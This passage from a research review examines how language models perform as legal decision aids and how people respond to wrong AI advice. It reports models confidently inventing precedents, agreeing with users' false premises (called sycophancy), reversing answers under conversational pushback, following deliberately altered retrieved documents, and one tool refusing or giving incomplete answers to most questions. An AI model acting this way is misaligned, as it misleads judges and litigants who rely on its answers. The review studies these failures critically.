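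Katz and Zamir found that people balanced law and justice but the models did not. The models largely ignored justice, in both their decisions and their reasons, when told to follow the law, and they disregarded the legal rules when told to decide by justice. Legal systems often make fairness part of the law through good-cause clauses and similar provisions, so a clerk who types "apply the law to these facts" may exclude an exception without realising it. A judge who then sees only the answer cannot tell whether a different instruction would have reversed it.

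Asking for reasons or showing precedents affected people's decisions but had little effect on the models' decisions. The models became somewhat less formalist when they were told to consider sympathy for the litigants, and also when they were asked to predict what a judge would decide instead of deciding the case themselves. The effect of asking for predictions suggests that the models had learned something in training about how judges bend rules, but did not use it when asked for their own decision. Even with these changes, the models remained far more rigid than people.

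The human departures from the rule are easier to defend as wise here than in the war crimes appeal, because justice, rather than a defendant's charm, weighed against the rule. But the balance between the two is a pattern across many people. Individual decisions varied much more among humans than among the models, so the misled appellant might win before one judge and lose before the next. Schauer's defence of strict rules addresses this situation.

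That defence does not apply to a related experiment on contracts, which Bar-Ilan University's *AI and the Law* summarises. When the other party to a contract faced real hardship, people sometimes waived their rights or even shared the loss. GPT-4o almost never shared a loss, and it treated strict enforcement as both legally and morally correct. It seems to have treated the right to enforce a contract as a duty to do so. But the law permits enforcement without requiring it, so a landlord who lets a sick tenant pay late breaks no rule. Strictness in this case does not protect anyone from an official's whims.

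### Better advocates and evidence that comes last

Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, found that models are not hard to persuade, even though they hold so firmly to rules. They used 15 real appeals on which the judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. A split decision suggests that competent lawyers could have gone either way. Four models of different ability wrote short arguments for each side. Twenty models, or versions of a model with different settings, then acted as judges. In each of the 24,000 trials, a judge model read the facts and one argument from each side.

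Because the advocates were assigned to sides at random, each would win about half the time if skill made no difference. Suttle and Lillis measured persuadability as how far an advocate's win rate was from one half. For two advocates with m₁ and m₂ wins in n trials against each other, it is |m₁ − m₂| / (2n), so a 75–25 split over 100 trials gives 0.25.

On average, the stronger advocate won between 58% and about 70% of the time, depending on which model judged. In the most lopsided pairings, usually GPT-5.1 against the older GPT-4o, it won from 63% to over 90% of the time. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the more capable judges in the test, the range was 73% to 79%.

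Some of this is healthy, since courts hear both sides partly because a good argument can raise a point the judge would have missed. To test how much content mattered, Suttle and Lillis gave some advocates a summary of the arguments the parties had made in the case. An advocate with the summary beat the same model without it in all eight match-ups, but mostly by small margins. The legal content therefore made some difference, but it is unclear how much of the remaining advantage came from style.

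Nobody has run the same contests with human judges, and Suttle (2026), in *Judge Dread?*, says it is unknown whether they are easier or harder to persuade than the models. Two law graduates compared pairs of the arguments. Both rated GPT-5.1's highest, as the models did, but neither rated GPT-4o's lowest, and they agreed on only 100 of the 180 pairs.

Sensitivity to the order of the two sides is harder to justify. Suttle and Lillis reran the contests between GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o with the order reversed. The result changed in 11% of trials when Gemini 3.1 Pro was judging, in 14% to 18% with GPT-5.1 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, and in 58% with GPT-5-nano, a small model on its lowest reasoning setting. GPT-5-nano had earlier looked like the hardest model to persuade, probably because it could not tell a good argument from a bad one, so better advocacy made little difference to its answers. A low persuadability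 score can therefore reflect either independent judgment or something close to guessing.

In *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026) compared how the order of evidence affects language models and people. They used six simplified Polish criminal cases from an experiment by Wojciechowski and colleagues, in which judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and laypeople rated a defendant's guilt from 1 (definitely innocent) to 10 (definitely guilty). Each case had an incriminating part and an exonerating part. Some participants read the incriminating part first and others last, and some gave a provisional rating after the first part. The table shows how many points higher the average final rating was when the incriminating part came last.

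| Who rated guilt | One rating at the end | Provisional rating, then final rating |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.84 | 1.77 |
| GPT-4o | 1.23 | 1.80 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.23 | 0.60 |

A rational judge would reach the same conclusion whichever evidence came first. If the incriminating evidence multiplies the odds of guilt by four and the exonerating evidence halves them, the odds double in either order. GPT-4o was at least as sensitive to order as people were. GPT-5.2, which is more than a year newer, was much less sensitive than people but still showed the effect. Giving a provisional rating increased the effect for both people and models, which matters to a judge who asks a chatbot for a first impression before uploading the other side's papers.

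Bessis and colleagues also tried three instructions based on common prompting advice: act as a legal expert, reason carefully, or be ready to justify the rating. None of them removed the effect. Telling GPT-4o to reason carefully reduced it by about 0.3 points, and telling GPT-5.2 to be ready to justify the rating increased it by about 0.4 points. The researchers did not test asking the models to write out their reasoning before giving a rating, which might work better.

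In another test, Suttle and Lillis gave each model an argument against its own first conclusion. Claude Sonnet 4.5, on its higher reasoning setting, switched in 11% of cases when it saw only the facts and the opposing argument, but in 55% when the argument came as a user's reply to its earlier answer. GPT-5.1, by contrast, switched less often in conversation. A judge who tests a chatbot's conclusion by arguing against it may therefore change its answer for reasons unrelated to the merits.

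### How a formalist model can still be swayed

These results are compatible if a model's formalism limits which considerations count without setting how much weight each one gets. In the war crimes appeal, GPT-4o left out the defendant's character, as a formalist would. But a formalist does consider an advocate's arguments about a statute's wording or an earlier case. When the law gives some support to both sides, as it does in a split appeal, a model that excludes sympathy still has to weigh these arguments against each other, and skilful drafting can affect which side wins.

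Nobody offers the order of statements as a reason for a decision. Order affects how a model processes the text, so a model can exclude every irrelevant reason and still be sensitive to order. Bessis and colleagues suggest that later statements in ordinary writing often update or conclude what came before, and that models may have learned this pattern from their training text.

Posner's explanation for the indifference to sympathy is also about training. In the 2026 lecture, he said that models learn the "official story" of law from judicial opinions, which give formal reasons and leave out other influences on judges. Judges rarely admit in an opinion that they felt sorry for someone. If Posner is right, the models have learned how judges justify decisions, which may differ from how judges make them.

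Sympathetic facts may therefore have to be presented as a legal argument before they affect a model's decision. The misled appellant might not succeed by describing her distress, while a lawyer who argued that a court cannot enforce a deadline it misstated would be offering a legal reason. Someone without a lawyer could describe the same facts and lose. No experiment has tested this directly, but the possibility adds to Suttle's concern that persuadable systems favor whoever can afford the best advocate, human or AI. Suttle and Lillis found that arguments based mainly on a law's text won more often than arguments based mainly on its purpose. This looks like formalism, though advocates may turn to purpose when the text is against them.

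Models may be less strict when they have to decide what happened, because a legal rule is little help in deciding which witness to believe. In NYU Shanghai's *Large Language Models as Jurors*, GPT-4o, OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet acted as jurors in sexual assault cases. The models were more consistent than human jurors and less likely to convict, but they showed some of the same psychological biases.

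OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released stronger models than those in these experiments. Sensitivity to order fell between GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, while adherence to the law rose from over 90% with GPT-4o to 100% with GPT-5, although on different cases. If both trends continue, newer models will be less sensitive to order but no more likely to make exceptions. Two generations from one company are weak evidence for a trend, and Katz and Zamir's experiments are worth repeating on current models.

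### Is the average judge a fair standard?

The law usually permits a range of sentences, so there is seldom a single legally correct one. Researchers at the University of Haifa collected sentences from 123 retired judges in two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence, and gave the same cases to GPT, Gemini and Claude models (*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers*, 2026). The models' sentences varied less than the judges' did, and every model deviated less from the judges' average than the judges did. The researchers conclude that properly prompted models can sentence more accurately than judges.

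A program that gives consistent answers can easily be closer to the judges' average than the judges themselves typically are. Suppose five judges impose sentences of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 years in the same case. Their average is 6 years, and they are 2.4 years away from it on average. A program that prints "8 years" for every case, without reading any of them, is only 2 years away.

The researchers accept that nobody knows the correct sentence. They call the average a conservative benchmark and argue that a model that comes closer to it than the judges do is also closer to any plausible correct sentence. This does not follow, as the same five judges show.

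| If the correct sentence is | Judges' average error | Error of the "8 years" program |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 2.8 years | 4 years |
| 6 years | 2.4 years | 2 years |
| 8 years | 2.8 years | 0 years |

Four years is a plausible answer, since one of the five judges chose it and another chose a lower number. If four years is correct, the program does worse than the judges despite being closer to their average. A model that is slightly too harsh could likewise look accurate if the judges' average were also too harsh.

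The judges' average sentence is a good standard when they share the same aim and err at random, because their errors tend to cancel out, but a poor one when they disagree about what punishment is for. If half would give a young first offender two years to allow for rehabilitation, and half would give ten to deter others, the average is six years, which none of them would defend.

The Haifa study is better evidence about disparity. When an offender's sentence depends on which judge hears the case, the system is unfair whatever the correct sentence is, and a model might reduce that unfairness. But a program that gave everyone six years would also be consistent, and two cases are too few to show whether the models' sentences change when they should. The Bar-Ilan page proposes judging legal AI on accuracy, consistency, bias, sensitivity and persuasiveness, which would at least show when a model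 is consistent but not sensitive.

Consistency can also spread a mistake. A judge who sentences too harshly affects only the people who come before that judge, and a defence lawyer can cite colleagues' lighter sentences on appeal. If every court relied on the same harsh model, everyone would get the harsh sentence and lawyers would have no lighter ones to cite. Bessis and colleagues make a similar point about order effects, warning that a shared system with a consistent bias could amplify biased decisions instead of reducing them.

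## Tests of how often legal AI is wrong and sure of itself

A judge who asks a language model a legal question usually sees one confident-sounding answer, with no sign of how close the model came to giving a different one. Since 2024, researchers have tested how far that confidence can be trusted by comparing models' stated confidence with their accuracy, repeating and rewording questions, and altering the documents the models work from.

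### Why wrong answers sound like right ones

*Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024) explains that a language model builds its answer one word or word fragment at a time, giving each possible next one a probability based on all the text before it and choosing a likely one. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of asking for the year of *Brown v. Board of Education*. Nearly all the probability should fall on 1954, because the training text repeats that date so often. For an obscure case, 1931 might get 8% and a dozen other years about 7% each. The model can still write "The court decided the case in 1931", the same sentence it would write if 1931 had a probability of 99%. Legal writing probably makes this worse, since judges and textbook writers state the law flatly and seldom say they can't remember it.

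Developers could train a model to answer "I don't know", but many tests discourage it. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A guess with a 10% chance of being right scores a tenth of a point on average, while a blank scores nothing. A developer who trains or selects models by that score will end up with one that guesses. If the test instead deducted three points for each wrong answer, guessing would raise the average score only when the chance of being right was above 75%. That scoring would better reflect the stakes in court, where an invented precedent does far more harm than an admission of ignorance.

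Current models differ widely in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining, among the questions it fails to answer correctly. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) reports a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) reports 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and 11% and 4% for two versions of Google's Gemini 4. The firm calls this a hallucination rate, but it leaves out the questions a model answers correctly. A model that answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and guesses on 59% of the other 40 gives about 24 wrong answers. At 4%, it would give one or two. The test covers general factual knowledge, not law, so the figures do not predict how often these models invent a precedent, but they do suggest that frequent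 guessing is avoidable.

### Putting a number on overconfidence

Researchers often summarise calibration in one figure, the expected calibration error. They sort a tool's answers into groups by stated confidence, find the gap in each group between average confidence and the share of right answers, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

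Here N is the number of answers and n_b is the number in group b. A score of zero is perfect. Suppose a tool answers 20 questions about appeal deadlines.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10 | 7 | 70% | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 80% | 5 | 3 | 60% | 0.20 | 0.050 |
| 60% | 5 | 3 | 60% | 0 | 0 |

The expected calibration error is 0.175, so stated confidence is off by 17.5 percentage points on average. A tool that was right 65% of the time and attached "65% sure" to every answer would have an error of zero, but its confidence scores would not help a judge decide which answers to check. The figure also doesn't show how confident the tool was when it was wrong. In the table, three of the seven wrong answers came at 95% confidence, and a busy reader is least likely to check those.

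### The first measurements

Dahl and colleagues made the first systematic measurements of how often language models hallucinate about law. They drew 5,000 cases at random from each of the three levels of the US federal courts and asked four models fourteen kinds of question about them. The questions ranged from naming the court that decided a case to judging whether two precedents agree. On questions with a checkable answer, GPT-4 hallucinated 58% of the time and Meta's Llama 2 88%. On whether two precedents agreed, the models did little better than random guessing.

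Most cases in a random sample are ones few people ever ask about, and the models did better on famous cases. The 58% is therefore a poor estimate of how often a lawyer with an ordinary question got a wrong answer in 2024. The more important result is that errors were most common for cases from the trial courts, where most litigants appear.

All four models were overconfident. The expected calibration error was 0.057 for Google's PaLM 2, 0.099 for GPT-3.5, 0.190 for GPT-4 and 0.421 for Llama 2. GPT-4 made the fewest errors but was less well calibrated than PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5, which were weaker models. The researchers had to extract the confidence scores themselves, so even PaLM 2's low calibration error would not have helped someone who read only its prose.

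Dahl and colleagues also asked questions with a false premise, such as the year in which the Supreme Court overruled a case that it never overruled. Models often supplied a year. Llama 2 seldom did, but partly because it tended to deny that real cases and justices existed. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) calls it sycophancy when a model builds an argument for a user's mistaken view instead of correcting it. People without lawyers are probably most at risk, because they are the most likely to start from a mistaken premise.

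Those models answered without retrieving documents. Commercial legal research tools retrieve documents and give them to the model, a method called retrieval-augmented generation, which some vendors had advertised as eliminating hallucinations. Magesh and colleagues asked three such products more than 200 questions and checked the answers by hand. LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI answered 65% of questions correctly and hallucinated on roughly 17%. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research answered 42% correctly and hallucinated on about 33%. Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI also hallucinated on roughly 17%, but it gave incomplete answers, including refusals, to more than 60%.

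Ask Practical Law AI often refused to answer, which made it safer per question but did not make its answers more trustworthy. If over 60% of its responses were incomplete and 17% were hallucinated, at most about 23% were right. When it gave a complete answer, then, it was right less than 60% of the time, about the same as Westlaw's tool and well below Lexis+ AI's 79%.

Retrieval fails in law partly because similar wording does not make a document relevant. A passage can closely match the question but come from the wrong state or describe a rule that a later court abolished. Lexis+ AI, for example, gave the "undue burden" test for abortion laws from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court overruled in 2022. Westlaw's tool invented a paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules.

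Vendors have since changed these products. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) warns against applying the Stanford results to current versions, but also notes *U.S. v. Farris*, in which a federal appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel, apparently after August 2025. The case shows that errors still reach courts, but one brief can't show how often. A new release won't necessarily make fewer errors than the last, since citation hallucination no longer falls steadily with newer ChatGPT models, as a later section explains.

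### Wrong at nine out of ten

*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, August 2026) gave 60 short problems in Indian contract law to three newer systems: ChatGPT (running GPT-5.2), the free version of Perplexity, and Meta AI inside WhatsApp. The prompt told each system to act as the equivalent of a Supreme Court justice and give a definitive verdict, the supporting statute, and a confidence score from 1 to 10. The researchers counted wrong verdicts given at 9 or 10 as high-confidence errors.

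| System | Right verdicts | Average confidence | Wrong verdicts | Wrong at 9 or 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 53 of 60 (88.3%) | 9.4 | 7 | 4 |
| Perplexity | 46 of 60 (76.7%) | 8.8 | 14 | 9 |
| Meta AI | 41 of 60 (68.3%) | 9.1 | 19 | 19 |

In one problem, a buyer hired someone else to complete a deal without first notifying the seller, and sued for the cost. The statute requires 30 days' written notice, but Perplexity produced a seven-day period that does not exist.

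John and colleagues divide the high-confidence errors by all 60 cases, giving rates of 6.7%, 15.0% and 31.7%. A lawyer would rather know what share of the confident verdicts were wrong. If 9 out of 10 means 90% sure, that share should be no more than 10%. Meta AI's was clearly higher. It was nearly a third if Meta AI gave a 9 or 10 in all 60 cases, and higher still if it gave fewer. By the same reasoning, Perplexity's share was at least 15%.

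ChatGPT performed better than the study's phrase "inertia of confidence" suggests. Its confidence scores were whole numbers, so to average 9.4 it must have given a 9 or 10 in at least 41 cases. Its four confident errors were therefore at most about 10% of those cases. Its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by about six percentage points, but with 60 cases that gap could be chance. The researchers acknowledge that the prompt may also have inflated all the scores, because it demanded a definitive ruling from a very senior judge. Yet the best answer to one problem was that the law remained unsettled.

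The study's explanation for the errors has less support than its count of them. John and colleagues suggest that decades of old judgments outweigh a 2018 statute in the models' training. On the ten problems about the area of law the statute covers, the three systems got seven, six and five right. On the ten problems about damages and contract terms, where the older law still applies, they got eight, seven and six. Each system did worse by only one problem, which is very weak evidence that new statutes are especially difficult for them.

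John and colleagues also surveyed a convenience sample of 380 Indian law students about their checking habits. Most (78.9%) had come across a fake citation from an AI tool, and 71.1% had received no formal training in the ethical use of AI. A little over half (52.6%) cross-checked AI answers only "sometimes". Students who had come across fake citations several times rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5, against 2.8 for students who had never seen one. The researchers cautiously suggest that a bad experience teaches people to check. It is at least as plausible that students who check more find more fakes, because a student who never looks up a citation will not discover that it is fake. If so, some of the 21.1% who reported no fakes had missed them.

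### Asking again, and asking differently

If a model's answer reflects a settled view of the law, asking again should produce the same answer. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, tested this with 500 federal appeals on which the judges had split two to one. They reduced each case to three paragraphs of facts and one of argument for each side, then asked each model 20 times who should win. They set the models' randomness to zero, which in theory makes the output identical, but Claude 3.5 still picked each side at least once on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. The cause may be tiny rounding differences between the servers that run the model.

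The test is strict because it counts a question as unstable if even one of 20 runs gives a different answer, and many of the unstable questions for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 had only about one such answer. The questions were also chosen to be hard. A legal expert who compared opposite answers from the same model found neither analysis unsound; the answers gave different weight to the same considerations. So a judge could not have spotted the problem by reading the reasoning carefully. When three human judges split, the published dissent shows that the case was close, but someone who runs a model once sees a single answer and can't tell whether it is the one the model gives most often.

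A stable model can still be inaccurate. Claude 3.5 was by far the most stable, but it agreed with the real court on only 52.9% of the questions, about the same as GPT-4o.

Small changes in wording cause larger swings in the models' answers. Some American judges have asked chatbots what ordinary people understand by a word in a contract or statute. Judge Kevin Newsom, for example, asked about "landscaping" in a dispute over whether insurance covered an in-ground trampoline. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2026) tested this use on 15 models with 138 insurance scenarios, each worded nine ways. The wordings asked for the same judgment but reversed "yes or no", added "not", or asked whether the model agreed with a statement. All nine wordings produced the same judgment in only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario.

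That figure makes the models look worse than they are. One of the questions was whether the reader disagrees that someone is not covered, a wording that confuses people too. Several of the models were small or had no training in following instructions, and three gave the same verdict in every scenario. GPT-4, the strongest, gave the same judgment on all nine wordings in only 5 of the 138 scenarios, but on at least seven of the nine in 125. Even without the four most troublesome wordings, the remaining five produced the same judgment in only a third of cases across all the models. A party who wants a particular answer can keep rewording the question until the model gives it, then show the court only the last attempt.

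The researchers also compared the models with more than 1,300 people who had judged the same scenarios. On the plainest wording, GPT-4's output predicted the majority view 83% of the time, compared with 61% for always guessing "covered". In one scenario, a sculptor fills a bathtub with paint, the tub cracks, and the paint ruins the walls. The policy covers water damage from "an internal source". GPT-4 put nearly all its probability on "covered", but only 17% of people agreed. The newer models in the Artificial Analysis tests may be much steadier, but a judge would need to see that tested before citing one as evidence of what a word means.

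### When the documents are wrong

Retrieval gives a model better information only if the retrieved documents are accurate. In *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how one European Union act affects another, for example by repealing it or extending its validity. Seven models answered from memory, then with the true documents, then with versions in which the researchers had changed dates, scope or the relation between provisions. The prompt let the models ignore material that looked misleading. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for three of the models, along with results for altered documents in a parallel medical test.

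| Model | Law, from memory | Law, true documents | Law, altered documents | Medicine, altered documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5 | 97.5 | 14.0 | 18.8 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6 | 92.5 | 13.4 | 54.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.7 | 68.0 | 31.8 | 11.9 |

Random guessing among four options would score 25%. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored well below that, so the altered text led it to particular wrong answers rather than just confusing it, including on many questions it had got right from memory. Altering only a fifth of the material cut the accuracy of a smaller version of GPT-OSS from 88.4% with true documents to 35.7%.

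Molfetta and colleagues argue that law is especially vulnerable because legal truth depends on authority, whereas medicine rests on stable biological facts. Their results only partly support this. The two GPT-OSS models did far better in medicine than in law, but four of the seven models did worse in medicine. The word "sycophancy" is also debatable. A lawyer who received only a falsified regulation might well be misled too, and a model that relied on its training data instead of the documents would be useless whenever the law had changed. The lawyer, however, can look up the official text. A court that uses a tool to summarise a party's brief should expect any misquoted statute to pass into the summary.

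### A whole judgment

Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, gave three models the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. Unlike human candidates, the models had access to a database of statutes and past rulings. The written part covers more of what a judge writes than short questions do. Candidates draft a judgment from a set of facts and need 50 points out of 100 to pass. The official examiners gave GPT-4.1 37 points, Claude 4 Sonnet 30, and Bielik, a smaller Polish model, 8. All three scored zero out of 30 for their use of legal provisions. GPT-4.1 based its reasoning on a problem that was not in the facts.

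Karp and colleagues report that the drafts at first gave even the examiners the impression of a legally valid judgment, which disappeared only on close reading. The researchers also gave the drafts to GPT-4o, along with the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis, and it awarded them 88, 90 and 85 points. Its language scores for the two stronger models were within one point of the examiners' scores, out of ten. For legal provisions, it gave every draft 28 out of 30, while the examiners had given them all zero. GPT-4o could evidently recognise legal style but not whether the law was right, even when it had the correct analysis.

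This was one case in one specialised field, and the examiners knew that machines had written the drafts, which may have made their marking harsher. They said the drafts were too poor for this to matter. Bias might explain some of a gap of 50 points or more, but hardly all of it. The models did well on narrower work. GPT-4.1 extracted procedural facts from 101 real cases with about 98% accuracy, but these facts, such as filing dates and whether a party had paid the fee, are also the easiest for a clerk to verify.

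### Real citations that do not support the claim

The measured hallucination rate of legal AI depends on what counts as a hallucination. If only invented cases count, a tool that links every sentence to a real document will score almost perfectly. Magesh and colleagues also counted answers that falsely assert that a source supports a statement. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position*, argue that a legal claim needs what they call warrant, meaning that the cited authority must exist, support the claim, apply to the case, be current, and carry the legal weight that the answer gives it. A quotation from a dissenting opinion fails the last condition if the answer presents it as binding law.

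In the main example, someone who has lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs asks whether the deadline to appeal is 30 days. A tool might say yes and cite Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 4(a)(1)(A). The rule is real, concerns appeal deadlines, and does say 30 days. But the next paragraph of the rule allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party. A reader who got that answer on day 40 might give up an appeal that was still open.

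This definition arguably stretches "hallucination" to cover ordinary legal mistakes, which human lawyers make all the time. It also makes counting hallucinations require more judgment, since lawyers often disagree about whether a case supports a proposition. Taranukhin and Shwartz allow for this by treating a good-faith argument as warranted if it states the current law accurately and discloses contrary authority. So far they have only demonstrated their labels on 18 sample answers they wrote themselves. These show that the labels can distinguish a citation that merely exists from one that supports the claim, but they don't provide a hallucination rate for any actual product.

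The practical argument for the wider definition is stronger than the linguistic one. Checking that the citation exists would not catch the error, as with the reversed case that the UK judge received, and a real citation gives a hurried reader less reason to look further.

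## Laboratory experiments on people who receive wrong advice

Psychologists can test whether people catch a machine's mistakes by deliberately including false advice, giving people the information they need to see that it is false, and counting how many follow it. Research on automation bias began this way in the 1990s, in simulated cockpits. Later experiments studied decisions about guilt, bail and sentencing, though not all of them included deliberate errors.

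### The simulated cockpit

In the student experiment that Skitka reported to NASA, 80 undergraduates each flew eight short simulated flights. They had to keep a moving target centred with a joystick while also pressing a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half had a computer aid that announced these events and indicated which button to press. The experimenters warned this group that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a false instruction on another six.

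Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. When the aid gave a false instruction, students followed it 65% of the time, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. The missed events are the stronger evidence that the aid caused the errors, because students without the aid received no false instructions, so there is no comparison group for that result.

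Students with the aid relied on it even though they underestimated it. They guessed that it announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%, so blind faith does not explain these results. Students who said the aid let them off-load responsibility for the tasks followed more of its false instructions (a correlation of 0.66).

In a follow-up with 144 students, some worked alone and others worked with a co-pilot, who helped watch the instruments while doing multiplication problems. The pairs made as many errors as the people working alone. Telling students that they must verify every instruction had no effect, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each one. Explaining the two kinds of automation error and how to avoid them cut the number of false instructions that students followed from 3.84 out of six to 2.59, but did not reduce the number of events they missed.

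Trained pilots also followed wrong advice. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the warning system falsely reported an engine fire. Virtually all the pilots shut the engine down, although the researchers had reminded them beforehand of five other signs of fire. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs, leaving the engine running would be safer. They knew the right rule but did not apply it, so a judge's sincere statement that an AI summary always needs checking is poor evidence that the judge checks.

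In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that holding pilots accountable for their performance made no significant difference. But pilots who said they felt accountable for how they worked with the automation double-checked it more often and made fewer errors. The group's *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (1996) reports the same link among students. However, the researchers did not create this feeling, and conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check more. Reminding judges that the decision is theirs is closer to the imposed accountability, which had no significant effect.

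The pilots also tended to "remember" expected warning signs that had not been there. If judges do the same, a judge asked months later whether the file supported a risk score could honestly give a wrong answer.

### Testimony against a fictitious AI

In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked 150 people in Spain to judge three defendants, accused of homicide, threats and trespassing. For each defendant, participants read seven witness statements that all pointed to guilt or all pointed to innocence, though two were somewhat ambiguous. A supposed AI system rated the probability of guilt as high or low. The researchers set its ratings to match the statements for the first two defendants and contradict them for the third.

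Two groups of participants completed the same two steps for each defendant, in opposite orders. In one step, they judged the probability of guilt (high, medium or low) without the AI's rating on the screen. In the other, they saw the AI's rating and either confirmed or changed it. Agudo and colleagues randomly assigned 74 people to judge first and 76 to see the AI's rating first.

For the third defendant, 66.2% of the people who judged before seeing the AI's wrong rating gave a judgment that matched the testimony, compared with 36.8% of those who saw the rating first. Because the order was random, seeing the rating first very probably caused the difference. The rating also continued to influence people after it was no longer on the screen.

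When the people who had judged first then saw the wrong rating, the share whose answer matched the testimony fell from 66.2% to 43.2%. In the AI-first group, the share was 34.2% with the rating on the screen and 36.8% afterwards. Those people never judged the third defendant without having seen the AI's rating, so how far their accuracy fell is unknown. The difference between 43.2% and 34.2% could be due to chance. Judging first therefore produced a better first judgment but not clearly a better final decision. A later section on safeguards discusses this problem.

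Only 25 of the 150 participants (16.7%) endorsed the AI's wrong rating. Accuracy could still be low because the scale had three points, and anyone who agreed with neither the witnesses nor the AI must have chosen "medium". Subtracting the participants who agreed with either one from the total gives the number who chose "medium".

| Answer on the third defendant, with the AI's rating on screen | Judged first | Saw the AI first |
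|---|---|---|
| Matched the testimony | 32 | 26 |
| Medium | 32 | 35 |
| Matched the AI | 10 | 15 |

In the judge-first group, 17 fewer people were right after seeing the AI's rating than before. At most ten of those who abandoned the right answer could have switched to the AI's answer. At least seven therefore switched to "medium", a change that a study measuring only agreement with the AI would miss.

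Moving to the middle can be rational. Someone who is 80% sure that a defendant is innocent, and then hears the opposite from an independent source that is right two times in three, should become only 67% sure, which is fairly labelled "medium". But this calculation applies only if the AI has information beyond the same seven statements or interprets them better than the person does.

The legal effect of a shift to "medium" depends on its direction. A criminal court has to acquit someone whose guilt is only moderately probable, so an innocent defendant still goes free if the rating rises from "low" to "medium". A defendant whom every witness incriminates also goes free if the rating falls from "high" to "medium". In a prison that grants leave by risk level, an inmate whose rating rises from "low" to "medium" could lose a weekend at home.

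The AI's rating also helped when it was right. In the AI-first group, 63.2% judged both of the first two defendants correctly, compared with 35.1% of those who judged before seeing the rating. The second figure is surprisingly low for cases in which all the testimony pointed one way. Many people apparently preferred "medium" even without advice.

Agudo and colleagues ran a second experiment with 260 Spanish speakers from several countries, partly to get a finer measure. Participants judged nine defendants, and the AI was wrong about three. The researchers dropped the ambiguous statements and asked each participant to judge guilt on a scale from 0 to 100. When the witnesses pointed to innocence and the AI wrongly indicated guilt, the average judgment was 18.1 among people who judged first and 28.2 among people who had seen the AI's assessment first. When the witnesses pointed to guilt, the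 averages were 79.8 and 70.8.

Wrong advice shifted the average by nine or ten points but left it well on the correct side of 50. Judgments also varied more among people who had seen the wrong rating, which suggests that some of them shifted a lot and others hardly at all. When the AI was right, the two groups did not differ reliably, so this experiment again found harm from wrong advice but not the benefit from correct advice seen in the first experiment.

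The second experiment does not establish that wrong advice again worsened the final decisions of people who had first judged accurately, although Agudo and colleagues conclude that it did. Participants gave their own judgment on the 100-point scale but revised the AI's rating on the three-point one, so there is no before-and-after comparison. In the judge-first group, only 31.3% were right about all three defendants for whom the advice was wrong. This figure is low partly because it requires three correct answers. A person with a 68% chance of being right about each defendant would get all three right only 31% of the time.

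Fewer than a quarter of the participants endorsed any of the three wrong ratings. By contrast, officials in Catalonia almost never depart from the ratings of the real prison risk tool that the experiment imitated. Neither experiment had a comparison group that got the same rating from a human colleague, so the shift may be ordinary anchoring.

### When the errors are the tool's own

Two experiments from 2019 used real defendants and working statistical tools that made their own errors. In *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi (2019) asked 103 Americans, most of whom had served on a jury, to predict whether each of 50 Florida defendants would commit another crime within two years. After each prediction, participants saw the tool's prediction and a note that the tool was right for 68% of defendants. They could then change their own prediction.

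Participants changed 390 of 5,150 predictions, or 7.6%. That rate understates their willingness to change, because they already agreed with the tool 71.7% of the time. In the 1,458 cases where they disagreed with it, they switched to its answer 340 times, or about 23%. The other 50 changes went against the tool, so participants sometimes changed their minds for other reasons. Their accuracy rose from 60.2% to 61.6%, still well below the tool's.

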